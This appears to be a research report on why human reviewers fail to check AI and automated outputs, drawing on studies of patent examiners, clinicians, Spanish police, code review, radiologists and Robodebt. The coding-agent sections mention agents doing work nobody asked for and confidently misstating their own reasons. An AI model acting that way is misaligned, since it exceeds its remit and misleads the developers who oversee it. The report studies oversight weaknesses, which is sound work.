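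Participants generally checked too little, but those who had encountered failures in training checked significantly more. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less. With only 24 participants, a change in checking, which the researchers could measure at every fault, is much easier to detect than a change in how many people follow a rare wrong diagnosis. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice with failures makes people check more, but weak evidence that this reduces their mistakes.

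This result can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, because simple practice with a reliable system mostly consists of seeing it work. Readers got that kind of practice from the first ten mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and workers probably get it in their first weeks with a good tool.

Workers get little practice with AI failures in their everyday work. Suppose a referee reviews 36 drafts a day, 2% of the drafts are wrong and the referee catches 30% of the errors. The referee will recognise about one error a week. The referee learns nothing from the missed errors, which may even make the tool seem more reliable. Referees who catch fewer errors also get less practice, although they need it more.

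Liu and colleagues suggest giving medical students AI-generated diagnoses that include plausible but physiologically inconsistent options, and having them find the inconsistencies. The method is untested, and it is unclear how much the practice would help people catch other kinds of mistakes. For example, a referee who had practised on drafts that cited the wrong statute would probably look up more citations, but might still not search the file for a document that the draft never mentions.

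### Does training make explanations more useful?

The experiments on training described so far don't directly test whether explanations work only, or work better, when reviewers have had training. To test that, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people the same AI outputs, with and without explanations, and compare how much the explanations help each group.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues with tutors and lay people comes closest to testing this claim, though it looks at professional expertise rather than a training course. If the claim were right, written reasons would widen the gap between how often people followed right verdicts and how often they followed wrong ones, especially among tutors. Instead, the gap narrowed by 4.0 points among tutors and by 2.3 points among lay people. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign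 that expertise made these explanations more useful.

Spillner and colleagues' unplanned comparison is more favourable to the claim, at least for written explanations. People with experience of AI used these explanations better than people without it. But experience isn't the same as training, since people who choose to use AI may also differ from non-users in other ways.

A plausible reason for the mixed results is that training can help only if the explanation contains an error a trained person can recognise, such as a misapplied statute.

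### Reviewers who know about the bias and follow it anyway

Training can teach reviewers to recognise a bad output, but they also have to want to reject it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions. Each one chose between two applicants 12 times.

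The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. For the hiring task, they had added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, they had received a small amount of money, seen it triple and decided how much to give back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or given back more money.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" AI, which used both, strongly favouring men and giving Germans a smaller advantage. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so people with the generic AI could see its bias in individual cases. The researchers also warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

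Participants followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because people sometimes overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred. Before seeing any applicants, 51% had said they preferred men and 60% had said they preferred Germans. German and Italian participants each tended to favour their own nationality.

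In an early account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Joint Research Centre, wrote that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. These can both be true if reviewers gave little weight to either system, so following the two equally often doesn't mean following them blindly. The important result for oversight is that the warning and the explanation didn't make reviewers more sceptical of the system that discriminated.

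Participants may have fully understood the warning. On the data the researchers used to build the systems, the generic AI predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. The researchers paid participants for performance and offered nothing for fairness, so someone who wanted to earn more had a reason to use the discriminatory advice. Neither more time nor better training in how the AI worked would have removed that reason.

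In the follow-up interviews and workshops, the 13 professionals who took part likewise said they put their company first when its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited volunteers for this part, and 13 people are too few to represent the whole sample, let alone the two professions. Still, employees who don't know whether their employer would back them if they overrode the AI have good reason to accept a recommendation they consider unfair.

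This relates to what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly. A recruiter may think this means filling posts quickly with strong performers, because their employer measures that. If the employer also wants them to catch discrimination, a course on AI bias could be wasted unless the employer says which goal takes priority and stops rewarding only fast, strong hires.

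The experiment differs from real hiring in important ways. Knowledge of the profession does little to help a recruiter predict who can add numbers quickly, and a successful applicant received only about 4 euros. Real recruiters might take discrimination more seriously when someone's livelihood is at stake, or when a rejected applicant could sue.

### Holding reviewers accountable

If reviewers care most about what their employer rewards, an employer could make them answer for the errors they approve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than people who were not. In the cost-benefit formula, accountability raises B, the reviewer's own stake in catching a mistake.

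Experiments with financial incentives give mixed results. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze study, but the threat of a penalty made some people worse at resisting wrong advice in the hotel review study. The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the answer. They could easily check a maze, but they had almost no way to tell a genuine review from a fake one. Raising B does little if d is close to zero, because a person who can't find the error gains nothing from trying harder. A penalty may then mostly make people anxious, and following the AI can seem safer.

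The EDPS notes that reviewers may also be reluctant to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct. Sánchez describes a similar dilemma for doctors, who may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one.

Suppose a referee has checked a draft and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong. If the employer treats wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections as equally serious, the referee does best to reject it. If a wrongful rejection brings the referee three times as much trouble as a wrongful approval, the expected trouble is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for rejecting the draft and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for approving it. A referee who wants to avoid trouble will approve the draft, and will reject one only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong. An employer who investigates every rejection but never looks at approvals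 may unintentionally create this kind of imbalance, and training the referee to find more errors would not correct it.

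## Workplace records: what happens to checking when volume rises

Rejecting an output can bring a reviewer more trouble than approving it, and in many jobs it also takes longer. The US Patent Office is an extreme case. The law presumes that an invention qualifies for a patent, so an examiner who refuses an application has to search for earlier inventions, explain in writing why they rule out the new one, and deal with the applicant's reply. Examiners hardly have to give any reasons for granting a patent, and they should grant it if time runs out before they find grounds for refusal.

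Most experiments on checking last no more than a few hours and use invented cases, whereas the Patent Office has records of real decisions over many years. These records don't involve AI, but they are the strongest evidence of how having less time affects checking at work.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

The patent office allows each examiner a set number of hours per application, and the allowance shrinks with promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. At GS-7, the lowest pay grade in the analysis, an examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. At GS-14, the highest, an examiner gets 23.4 hours. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance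 falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Examiners can spend more time on one application and less on another, but the office checks every two weeks whether they are meeting their quota.

Frakes and Wasserman used more than 1.1 million applications to compare each patent examiner with the same examiner at earlier grades. Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because the people who win promotion may always have granted more patents. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

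Experience is harder to rule out, because examiners gain years and promotions together. But they spend different lengths of time at each grade, particularly the higher ones. Their grant rates jumped at each promotion and fell again if they stayed at a grade long enough. If experience were making examiners more lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade, without losing any review time, and their grant rates didn't keep climbing with those rises.

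The table shows how examiners' decisions changed between GS-7 and GS-14, as their hours roughly halved.

| Measure | Average | Change | Change, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Earlier work cited in a patent that the examiner, not the applicant, supplied | 54.6% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
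| US patents that Europe and Japan both granted too | 44.2% | | −7.0 points |

The second row roughly measures how hard examiners searched, and it covers only the applications they granted. The third row is more revealing because an examiner who rejects an invention as obvious usually has to piece together several earlier sources, which takes longer than any other kind of rejection. Obviousness rejections fell the most as examiners were promoted, while other kinds mostly levelled out.

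The last row concerns whether the extra patents deserved to be granted. The European and Japanese offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application. Suppose an examiner used to grant 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices would have granted 48% of those patents, or about 29. After the promotions, the examiner grants 70 and the share falls to 41%, again about 29. On these figures, which are in line with the estimates, none of the ten extra patents would have passed both foreign offices. The real number is probably higher than zero, because only some inventors apply abroad and the foreign offices make mistakes too, but the extra patents do seem weaker than average.

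Less supervision could also explain some of the change. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on more decisions themselves, and supervisors may informally relax their oversight before then. Frakes and Wasserman think a shortage of time is a more likely explanation. Examiners who were just shirking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. For supervision to explain the pattern, supervisors would also have to relax as soon as someone was promoted and then gradually become stricter again. These are good arguments, but the records can't completely rule out an effect of supervision.

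### From patents to AI outputs

Patent examiners are trained professionals, and they still approve more when they have less time. Grant rates fell between promotions, and Frakes and Wasserman suggest that this was because examiners gradually learned to write better rejections, until the next promotion took away some of the time they needed to do so. If they are right, an employer who gives experienced reviewers less time per case because they work faster may lose much of the benefit of their experience.

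The results apply best to jobs where approving is also much quicker than rejecting. A Nevada benefits referee who rejects a draft may have to write the ruling themselves, so having less time should make them more likely to sign. Where reviewers have to justify approvals as fully as rejections, time pressure might not favour approval.

AI outputs may also contain fewer errors than patent applications. Examiners raised an obviousness objection to 72% of applications, so they had good reason to expect problems. A reviewer whose AI is right 98% of the time will find much less in an extra hour of checking. The time allowances differ too. Cutting a review from 45 hours to 23 leaves time for a substantial search, while cutting one from ten minutes to five may leave no time to open the file. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the patent results to support a general capacity limit on AI review, but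 calls that limit an uncalibrated hypothesis.

The study also can't show whether explanations need time to work, because every application the examiners reviewed included the applicant's own account of the invention.

Extra review time may pay for itself. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner got as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year, and the savings on later lawsuits would exceed the additional salaries. They calculated the drop in patents from the 18.6-point change, so it would be smaller with the estimate that accounts for experience.

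### Clinicians who dismiss alerts

Clinicians who get many computer alerts dismiss most of them. This is the opposite of automation bias, but dismissing an alert is the quickest response in a clinic, just as granting the application is at the Patent Office.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The software reminded them about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine, and warned them about allergies and drug interactions. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

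For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If a clinician who gets three reminders a visit accepts 20% of them, one who gets five will accept about 10%. Over 100 visits, the first clinician accepts 60 reminders and the second accepts 49. So if the additional reminders cause the drop, a clinic that adds more may have fewer accepted. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher.

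Clinicians may be ignoring reminders because they are overloaded, or because they have learned that most reminders are useless. Overloaded clinicians would read a reminder if they had time, but those who have learned to ignore reminders won't, even on a quiet afternoon. In the formula for whether checking is worthwhile, overload raises the value of each minute, while useless reminders lower the chance that reading one will help. Hiring more staff can reduce overload but won't make clinicians trust useless reminders.

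The results fit learning somewhat better than overload. Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. Those who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, even though the extra alerts should have added to any overload. Clinicians with sicker patients did accept fewer reminders, which would fit overload if complicated visits used up their attention. But this link narrowly lost statistical significance once Ancker and colleagues adjusted for other factors. They do, however, treat repeated reminders as a cause of overload, because clinicians have to spend time dismissing them.

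Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians stop responding to a reminder just because they have got used to it. They tracked six new reminders over time and found no decline in acceptance. So clinicians don't seem to tire of every reminder they see regularly, which suggests that a reminder's usefulness matters.

The finding about workload is weaker than it looks because annual patient totals are a poor measure of how rushed clinicians were during visits. A part-time clinician with back-to-back appointments may see fewer patients in a year than a full-time colleague with an easy schedule. The finding about repetition also has a problem. A reminder that a clinician ignores will probably appear again at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repetition as well as result from it. Ancker and colleagues also had no way of judging each of the more than one million reminders, so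 they can't say how many of the ignored ones were worth following.

More recent research doesn't fully separate overload from learning either. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who got fewer than 10. However, the study relied partly on self-reports, and wards with many alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. Effects were mainly negative in 30 of them and positive in 14. When false alarms were frequent, staff began to ignore alarms, and some turned them off.

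In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians blamed alert fatigue on time pressure and information overload as well as irrelevant alerts. But some said useless alerts didn't tire them at all, and one explained, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." A manager who looked only for tired or overworked staff would miss clinicians like these, who have time to read the alerts but no longer see the point.

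Referees who use an AI review tool could develop the same habit. If the tool showed a warning on every third draft and nearly all of those drafts were fine, referees would probably learn to ignore the warnings, and giving them more time wouldn't reverse that.

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire. VioGén, a system run by the Interior Ministry, uses the answers to calculate the risk that the man will attack her again. The officer can change this risk rating, which affects how much police protection she gets. VioGén uses a statistical formula that weights risk factors, not machine learning.

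*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers leave the system's rating unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, took this figure from a 2014 publication because the ministry had not given it access to the system's data. The audit also describes the figure as the share of officers who don't change the rating, which is a different claim. If 5% of ratings change, every officer might change one occasionally, or a few officers might make all the changes.

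According to the audit's conclusions, as they appear in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. The introduction is more cautious and attributes the workload claim to another author. That claim would matter most for staffing but has the least support, and no published caseloads accompany it to show how large the effect might be.

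The 95% figure shows that officers rarely change the rating, but they may still be checking it and usually finding it right. The figure also limits the share of errors they could have corrected, depending on how often the rating is wrong. If VioGén were wrong in 5% of cases, officers who changed 5% of ratings could have corrected every mistake, but if it were wrong in 20%, they could have corrected at most a quarter.

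It is hard to tell how often a risk rating is wrong. A high rating may lead the police to protect a woman so well that the predicted attack never happens, which makes the rating look like a false alarm. A woman with a low rating who isn't attacked may have been in serious danger but been lucky. A benefits ruling is easier to assess because another referee can compare it with the law and the file.

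The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a 2022 case in Madrid in which the VioGén algorithm rated Lobna Hemid low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Her death shows how serious the consequences of an uncorrected rating can be, but one case can't show how often officers miss such errors or whether this officer would have decided differently with more time.

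Lack of training could be as much of a problem as lack of time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police officers have been educated about gender-based violence and that some of those who haven't rely blindly on the score. An officer who doesn't recognise the signs of danger has little basis for changing a rating, however long the interview lasts. To separate the two problems, the ministry could have officers in a sample of cases record their own rating before they see VioGén's, and compare the results by caseload and training.

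### Twice the code for each reviewer

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of checking. To change a program, a developer submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges the proposed change into the main code. The log records who reviewed each pull request and what they wrote.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's labels.

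The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many as before. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The table starts from 100 pull requests before the surge and applies the published shares to the larger volume. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded.

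| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The number of pull requests that the company's reviewers commented on rose only about as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Nearly all of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review, and the number without human review grew ninefold. Over the same period, the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

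A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read every line and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the problem. But if reviewers checked twice as many pull requests just as closely as before, they would probably find more to comment on, unless the code had become much better or AI reviewers were catching the problems first.

The company's logs measure the total time a review took, but not how long anyone spent reading. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand them, but the pull requests may also have waited longer while reviewers reviewed other ones.

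Delays across the company eventually fell, but He and colleagues conclude that it kept pace by having work bypass human review, not by reviewing it faster. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval.

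### Why flat error rates are only partly reassuring

So far, the company has seen little sign of harm from the reduced checking. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Bug fixes, relative to new features, were no more common after AI-written pull requests than after developers' other work. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more of what AI had written for them.

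None of these measures captures a problem until someone notices it. If fewer people read the code, faults may take longer to find, and some will matter only when another developer tries to change the affected part of the program years later. He and colleagues had no data on customer incidents or on how easy the code was to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that quality held up.

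It is also possible that many of the human reviews the company skipped were not very useful. A one-line documentation change may not need a careful reader, and automated tests or AI reviewers may catch faults that people used to look for. If so, the company used its reviewers' time sensibly. The records don't show whether this happened or whether undetected errors slowly built up, because nobody thoroughly checked a random sample of the unreviewed code.

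The causal evidence is also weaker than in the patent study. Patent examiners lost hours at different, known times, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of time from other changes. He et al. used a similar approach to estimate how much AI increased developers' output, but they could only describe how reviewing changed across the company, where the AI tools, review policy and nature of the code were all changing at once. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new code projects, so other companies may not see as large an increase in output.

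Other companies are also turning to AI reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports from a survey and interviews that a rising volume of pull requests may push teams to use AI for review, but it found no sign that this removes the volume problem. Of the developers who answered questions about AI comments, 89% said they checked whether those on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. AI review can therefore save developers some reading, but it also gives them more output to check.

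### Permission requests from AI agents

Coding agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, may also ask a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. A high approval rate would be as ambiguous as VioGén's 95%, because nearly all of the requests may be harmless.

A company could learn more by recording how long people look at each request and whether they open the relevant file, and by inserting a few requests they should refuse. It could also avoid asking repeatedly about harmless steps. If developers respond to repetition as the clinicians in Ancker's study seem to, they will learn to clear requests with whichever click is quickest. That click may let the agent go ahead, whereas a clinician's click dismisses the software's advice.

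## Staff accounts and official inquiries

A log records which button a reviewer clicked, but not the reason. A clinician who dismissed an alert may have been in a hurry, or may have read it and disagreed. To find out which, researchers have to watch reviewers at work or ask them. One of the most detailed studies of this kind found experts who mostly ignored their AI, a problem missing from accounts of rubber-stamping.

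### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. Over ten months they watched the radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, most of them informal conversations during the working day.

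One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans and another for breast cancer on mammograms. A third judged the "bone age" of children with delayed growth from hand X-rays. In each department, radiologists consulted an AI tool after forming their own opinion. The tools gave no reasons for their results. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

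The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements. When the AI marked three spots that one of them hadn't flagged, he examined each spot on the scan, accepted two and rejected the third. The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. The pediatric radiologists, who judged bone age, looked at the X-ray again and rarely changed their minds.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
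|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | A circle around a suspected growth | Marks on suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Hardest part of the task | Finding every growth | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | Nothing very hard |
| Evidence for a second look | Many thin CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, health records | One X-ray and a textbook |
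| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated it, and regularly changed their opinion | Dismissed the AI's result | Looked again, kept their own answer |

The hospital's software would not have shown this difference. Radiologists in every department opened the AI's result, so click logs would have recorded them all as using the tool. A manager looking at override rates might even have mistaken the breast radiologists for the most careful reviewers, because they rejected the AI's results so often.

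### What differed in the chest department

The lung tool helped with chest radiologists' biggest worry, missing a growth. A CT scan can show hundreds of small white spots that are normal tissue or bone. A radiologist can test a suspicious one by scrolling through the neighbouring slices. If the spot continues from slice to slice, it is probably a blood vessel, and if it stops abruptly, it may be a growth. The AI gave no explanation, but it circled a specific spot that a trained person could check on the same screen, much like the highlighted path in the maze experiments.

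The checks still took extra time, but the chest radiologists thought it was well spent because the AI occasionally found something real that they had overlooked. One of them set a case aside when the AI's result failed to load, and only reluctantly finished it without the result.

The breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They struggled most to decide whether an abnormality was cancer, and a mark on the image did little to help. Often they had already seen the spot and judged it harmless. One said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." If the AI disagreed with a radiologist on 60 of 100 patients, and each disagreement took two minutes to review properly, that would add two hours to a day that already included up to five hours of reading.

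Judging bone age took less effort, and each radiologist did only seven or eight of these cases on a typical day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses. But the textbook has one picture for each year of age, so when the AI answered "11 years 8 months", the radiologists had no matching picture to compare it with. In one case, a radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, and the AI estimated close to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer. More time with the same images would probably not have helped her.

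The radiologists wondered whether the AI tool was using the wrist bones, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues learned that the algorithm could produce a map of the areas that mattered most to its result, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. A map centred on the wrist would have given these radiologists a reason to reject the AI's answer, and their training would have let them recognise it. This is the clearest case in the study where an explanation might have helped, though nobody tested it.

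### Whether lack of time was the cause

Wolczynski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the demands of engaging with AI drove two departments to give up on it. Lebovitz and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest that future research should examine whether the tool reduces the professional's doubts, how much time pressure there is, and how much other evidence is available for checking the result.

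Time pressure was high in all three departments, including the one that did engage. It explains the breast radiologists' behaviour better than the other departments', but the breast radiologists also complained that years of checking the AI's marks had rarely taught them anything. In the formula for whether a check is worthwhile, both groups' time had a high value, but the chest radiologists expected more from a check than the breast radiologists, who expected little. The study covered only three departments, which differed in several ways, so it can't show how much each factor mattered.

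It is also unclear whether the radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI. The researchers didn't have the long-term health records needed to tell which of its results were right. They describe a patient whom one breast radiologist had called back for more images of a suspicious area that the AI hadn't marked. A second radiologist judged the area benign after seeing the new images. Following the AI might have spared the patient a visit, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the area was harmless. They also don't know whether the chest radiologists' diagnoses were more accurate after they changed their minds.

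The study is therefore good evidence that experts can consult an AI as a formality without using its output, and that better access to evidence can matter as much as time. It is weaker evidence that more time would have led them to use it. The radiologists also worked at a well-resourced hospital with some of the world's leading experts, who may have been more confident in their own judgement than most reviewers.

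Lebovitz and colleagues don't think explanations would be enough either. Explanations could help professionals engage with an AI's result, but they take time to understand, and hospitals tend to buy AI to save time. If managers allow less time for each case because the vendor promised efficiency, they may cause the disengagement themselves.

### Preparing staff in English hospitals

The English health service has tried to introduce similar tools on a much larger scale, launching a £21 million programme in 2023 to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study from University College London, evaluated the preparations. The researchers interviewed 51 staff members and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and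 other activities, and read 166 documents.

The programme was meant to relieve overworked departments, but their staff first had to help choose a tool, connect it to local computer systems and complete safety assessments, on top of their clinical work. Some members of the selection panels said they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart, or had more technical documents than they could handle. The organisers had expected the tools to be in use from December 2023. The tools were running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024, and in 43 by June 2025.

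Most networks of trusts planned to train a few "super users", clinicians who would then teach their colleagues. In the sessions the researchers observed, the supplier demonstrated the software, including a bar showing the AI's confidence. Trainees also learned that they should finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and that their interpretation should take precedence.

That rule protects against overreliance, but it doesn't help a radiologist decide which reading is right when theirs differs from the AI's. A radiologist who applied it by always keeping their first reading would get no benefit from the AI. To use the tool well, staff would also need to know which findings it tends to miss and what counts as a good reason to change their own reading.

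Some senior clinicians also worried about who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, and the training didn't address this. Keeping track of who had been trained was difficult too. At one site the diagnostic system couldn't restrict access to particular people, so the department decided to keep a log of trained staff. Its managers recognised that a log would be much harder to keep in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

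Delays prevented Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) from studying how staff experienced the AI tools in practice, so the evidence in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* concerns preparation. The interviewees had worked closely on the rollout, so the evaluation may have missed colleagues who thought less highly of it.

The same team later studied the tools in use, and three of its members report in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) that staff were generally positive and valued the AI as a reassuring second pair of eyes. The chest radiologists in the American study felt similarly relieved when the AI found nothing. That confidence is justified only if the AI tends to catch what staff miss, and many trusts couldn't check whether it did. The evaluators were surprised by how poorly equipped trusts were to monitor the effects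 of AI.

The rollout also took staff time that a budget might not show. Clinicians and IT specialists sometimes managed the project on top of their regular duties, or left those duties altogether. In some places, their inexperience with such projects delayed the launch. A hospital that counts only the minutes the AI saves per scan will overlook the reading that clinicians didn't do while they were managing the project.

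### Developers who check the plan instead of the code

Software developers can see all the code that a coding agent writes, but the amount of it makes it difficult to review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 16 used agents several times a week.

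These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided large tasks into small ones whose results they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. One developer found that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast" and switched to writing detailed specifications.

When the agent had finished, the developers took several shortcuts in reviewing its work. Some read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, although participants also complained that agents do things nobody asked for. Some relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, which is only as safe as the tests are. Many skimmed the agent's summary or the names of the functions it had changed.

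The developers also skimmed the agent's explanations. One loved having its reasoning on the screen but admitted, "I don't read through every single thing it does." Another estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that one couldn't tell when. Explanations can still reassure people who like having them but don't read them.

Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". This developer had made time for the review but lacked much of the knowledge it required. Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. People in the used-car experiment also felt more confident when the AI's separate assessments agreed.

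Some of the shortcuts were sensible. A developer building a quick demonstration let the agent "run wild", while another, whose code became part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know what it did. Both checked the code as closely as the consequences of a mistake warranted. The careful developer still had to review code repeatedly, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code. If a fix takes three attempts, the developer has four versions to review.

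Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But they didn't examine the code, so they can't say how many errors got through or whether the shortcuts were good enough. They also chose experienced, frequent users at well-resourced companies, and these users mostly gave their agents small tasks. Less experienced developers, or people reviewing several hours of an agent's work, would probably find checking the work harder.

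### Lack of time as a stated reason

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a larger survey of what kept people from questioning AI outputs. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said whether and how they had thought critically about them.

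Some people said they didn't think critically about AI output because they lacked time. One participant, who worked in sales, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI to save time, with little left to think about the result. Others considered the task unimportant or didn't know enough to improve on the AI's answer. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

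The sales worker's account fits the effort theory well, since a quota makes each minute more valuable. But being busy is a more respectable excuse than being bored, so people may cite it too often. They can also report only the checks they know they skipped. Someone who opened the right document but didn't notice that it contradicted the AI would probably describe that as a successful check.

The survey shows that some workers believe they lack the time to check, but not how many errors they let through as a result or whether they would use extra time to check.

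### Robodebt: reviewers without the facts or the power to stop

Researchers usually need an employer's permission to watch its staff, and an employer whose reviews have failed badly is unlikely to give it. Official inquiries, courts and reporters can uncover such failures, but they choose cases because something went wrong, so their findings can't show how common the failures are. Although the three cases below involve simpler software than modern AI, each shows what can happen to a review when the organisation around it works badly.

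Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, the government often divided the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed 13,000 dollars.

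Before Robodebt, compliance officers normally investigated a mismatch, for example by getting payslips from the employer. The scheme largely removed that work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The targets that the EDPS criticises favoured volume over accuracy and gave officers little reason to keep investigating.

The officers needed the payslips, and permission to hold back a debt until they had them. More time per notice would have done little good on its own, because an officer who has only the annual figure can't work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

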